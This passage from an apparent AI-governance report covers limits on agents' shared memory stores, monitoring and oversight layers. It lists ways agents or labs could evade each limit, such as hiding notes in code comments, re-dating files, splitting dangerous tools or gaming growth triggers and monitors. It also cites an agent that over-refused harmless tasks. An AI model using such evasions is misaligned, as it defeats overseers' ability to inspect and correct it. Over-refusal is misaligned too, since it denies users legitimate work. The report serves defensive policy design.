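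According to the post, readable, limited changes are much safer than opaque ones because a monitor can read what agents have saved. But the post warns that a monitoring model without access to the store would have less information than the agents it watches, while one that reads the store might pick up the same ideas. It adds that agents may learn to get past a monitor if they can see how it scores their work. A laboratory should therefore keep the monitor's verdicts out of any file the agents can read.

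### Ways to limit a store

If the measurements show too much growth, a hold can restrict what agents save or how widely they share it. Each restriction would hinder alignment research to some extent, and a determined laboratory or agent could get around it.

| Limit | Cost to alignment research | How someone could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only store | Agents repeat each other's failures | Leave notes in code comments or results files |
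| Expiry date on every file | Agents rediscover things that are still true | Save an old file again with a new date |
| Separate store for each project | Good tools don't reach other teams | Call the whole laboratory one project |
| Review before a skill is shared | Delays, and work for reviewers | Split a dangerous tool into harmless-looking parts |
| Reset every few months | Good files disappear with the bad | Keep a copy elsewhere |
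| Retest after a set amount of growth | Secret tasks, and possibly a wait for results | Merge or replace files so that the total barely changes |

A read-only store is the strictest limit and the most damaging to research. Every new agent would lose the same hours to the fault in the job queue. The limit might also fail to stop accumulation, since agents have already shared information in ways nobody planned.

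Expiry dates are less disruptive than resets. If the laboratory saves 900 useful files a month, expiry after three months holds the store at about 2,700 files. A reset every three months lets the store reach the same size and then empties it, so agents have only half as many files on average. Expiry also removes old notes that have become false. Deciding when to renew a file is difficult. GitHub's practice of renewing whatever agents find useful makes sense for ordinary work, but during a hold it would keep the most powerful files forever.

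Giving each project its own store may reduce capability very little. In the code repair experiment described earlier, agents with a separate memory for each family of tasks did better than agents that shared one. Separation also limits how far a false or harmful note can spread. Projects would mainly lose access to each other's general tools, such as a reliable way to run experiments, but a laboratory could share these after review.

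Reading 900 files a month at five minutes each would take 75 hours, about half of a full-time job. But Liang and colleagues found that reading isn't enough. Raters judged 93% of the notes to be broader than the user's instruction, but how broad a note looked didn't consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions. A better review would run an agent on a set of safety tasks with and without the new file, and approve the file if the agent's behavior stayed the same. At the scale of Plan A, the reviewers would have to be AIs, and it's unclear who would check them.

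Adding cautionary files has a drawback too. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that an agent stayed safer when its memory included records of refusing harmful requests, but it completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too much.

A growth trigger should track more than the number of files. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for systems already on the market. A large change in capability would require a full new evaluation, a shift in behavior would require updated documentation, and a change to a component, such as the search system or the available tools, would require disclosure. During a hold, a new search tool should also lead to a retest. Abraham and Bucknall warn that companies may optimize for the tests the triggers use while their systems drift in ways those tests don't measure. They recommend changing the tests regularly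 and keeping some private.

The most sensible combination is probably separate stores by default, a behavioral review before any file is shared across projects, and the monthly measurement with an extra test whenever the search tool changes. The laboratory should also save a copy of the store every night. At 100 megabytes each, 180 copies take up only 18 gigabytes, and they let the laboratory undo a bad week without losing the months before it. It would then use full resets only in emergencies.

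### Oversight beyond the model

All of this assumes that the laboratory lets inspectors in. Goemans and colleagues discuss what else governments and companies could oversee. They would keep testing models, but ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. For a hold, inspectors might ask what 1,000 agents could add to a store in six months.

They also propose system governance, in which companies that build much more capable systems on top of someone else's model share the duty to test them and reduce the risks. This would cover a store built by a customer, which the model's developer may never see. The obstacle is finding the few important systems among a huge number of ordinary ones.

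Entity governance applies to the organization as a whole, through reporting channels, safety committees and perhaps a registration requirement. It fits a hold well because it could require a company to list all of its stores, including those no customer uses, and name someone responsible for them. Goemans and colleagues admit that such rules can turn into box-ticking, may favor established companies, and do little about openly released models.

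Agent governance would limit what agents can access, give each agent an identity, and regulate how agents communicate. If every saved file recorded which agent wrote it and which agents had read it, inspectors could trace a harmful note to all its readers. But nobody has good tests yet for what large groups of agents do together, and Goemans and colleagues think such tests are needed first.

Cloud companies could verify their customers' identities, look for signs of misuse, or watch for unusual computing patterns. Privacy law and contracts are obstacles to this monitoring, and Goemans and colleagues aren't sure that dangerous work would use enough computing to stand out. A store of finished tools makes such work harder to detect, because agents that reuse them need little computing.

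Goemans and colleagues argue that waiting until tests of models have clearly failed would leave governments unprepared, though critics may say that these proposals are premature and would spread regulators too thin. They accept that some risks will get past every layer, and want society to become better at absorbing them, for example by having DNA synthesis companies screen orders. Screening would still work against someone who had filled a store on a private computer, using an open model that no inspector could reach.
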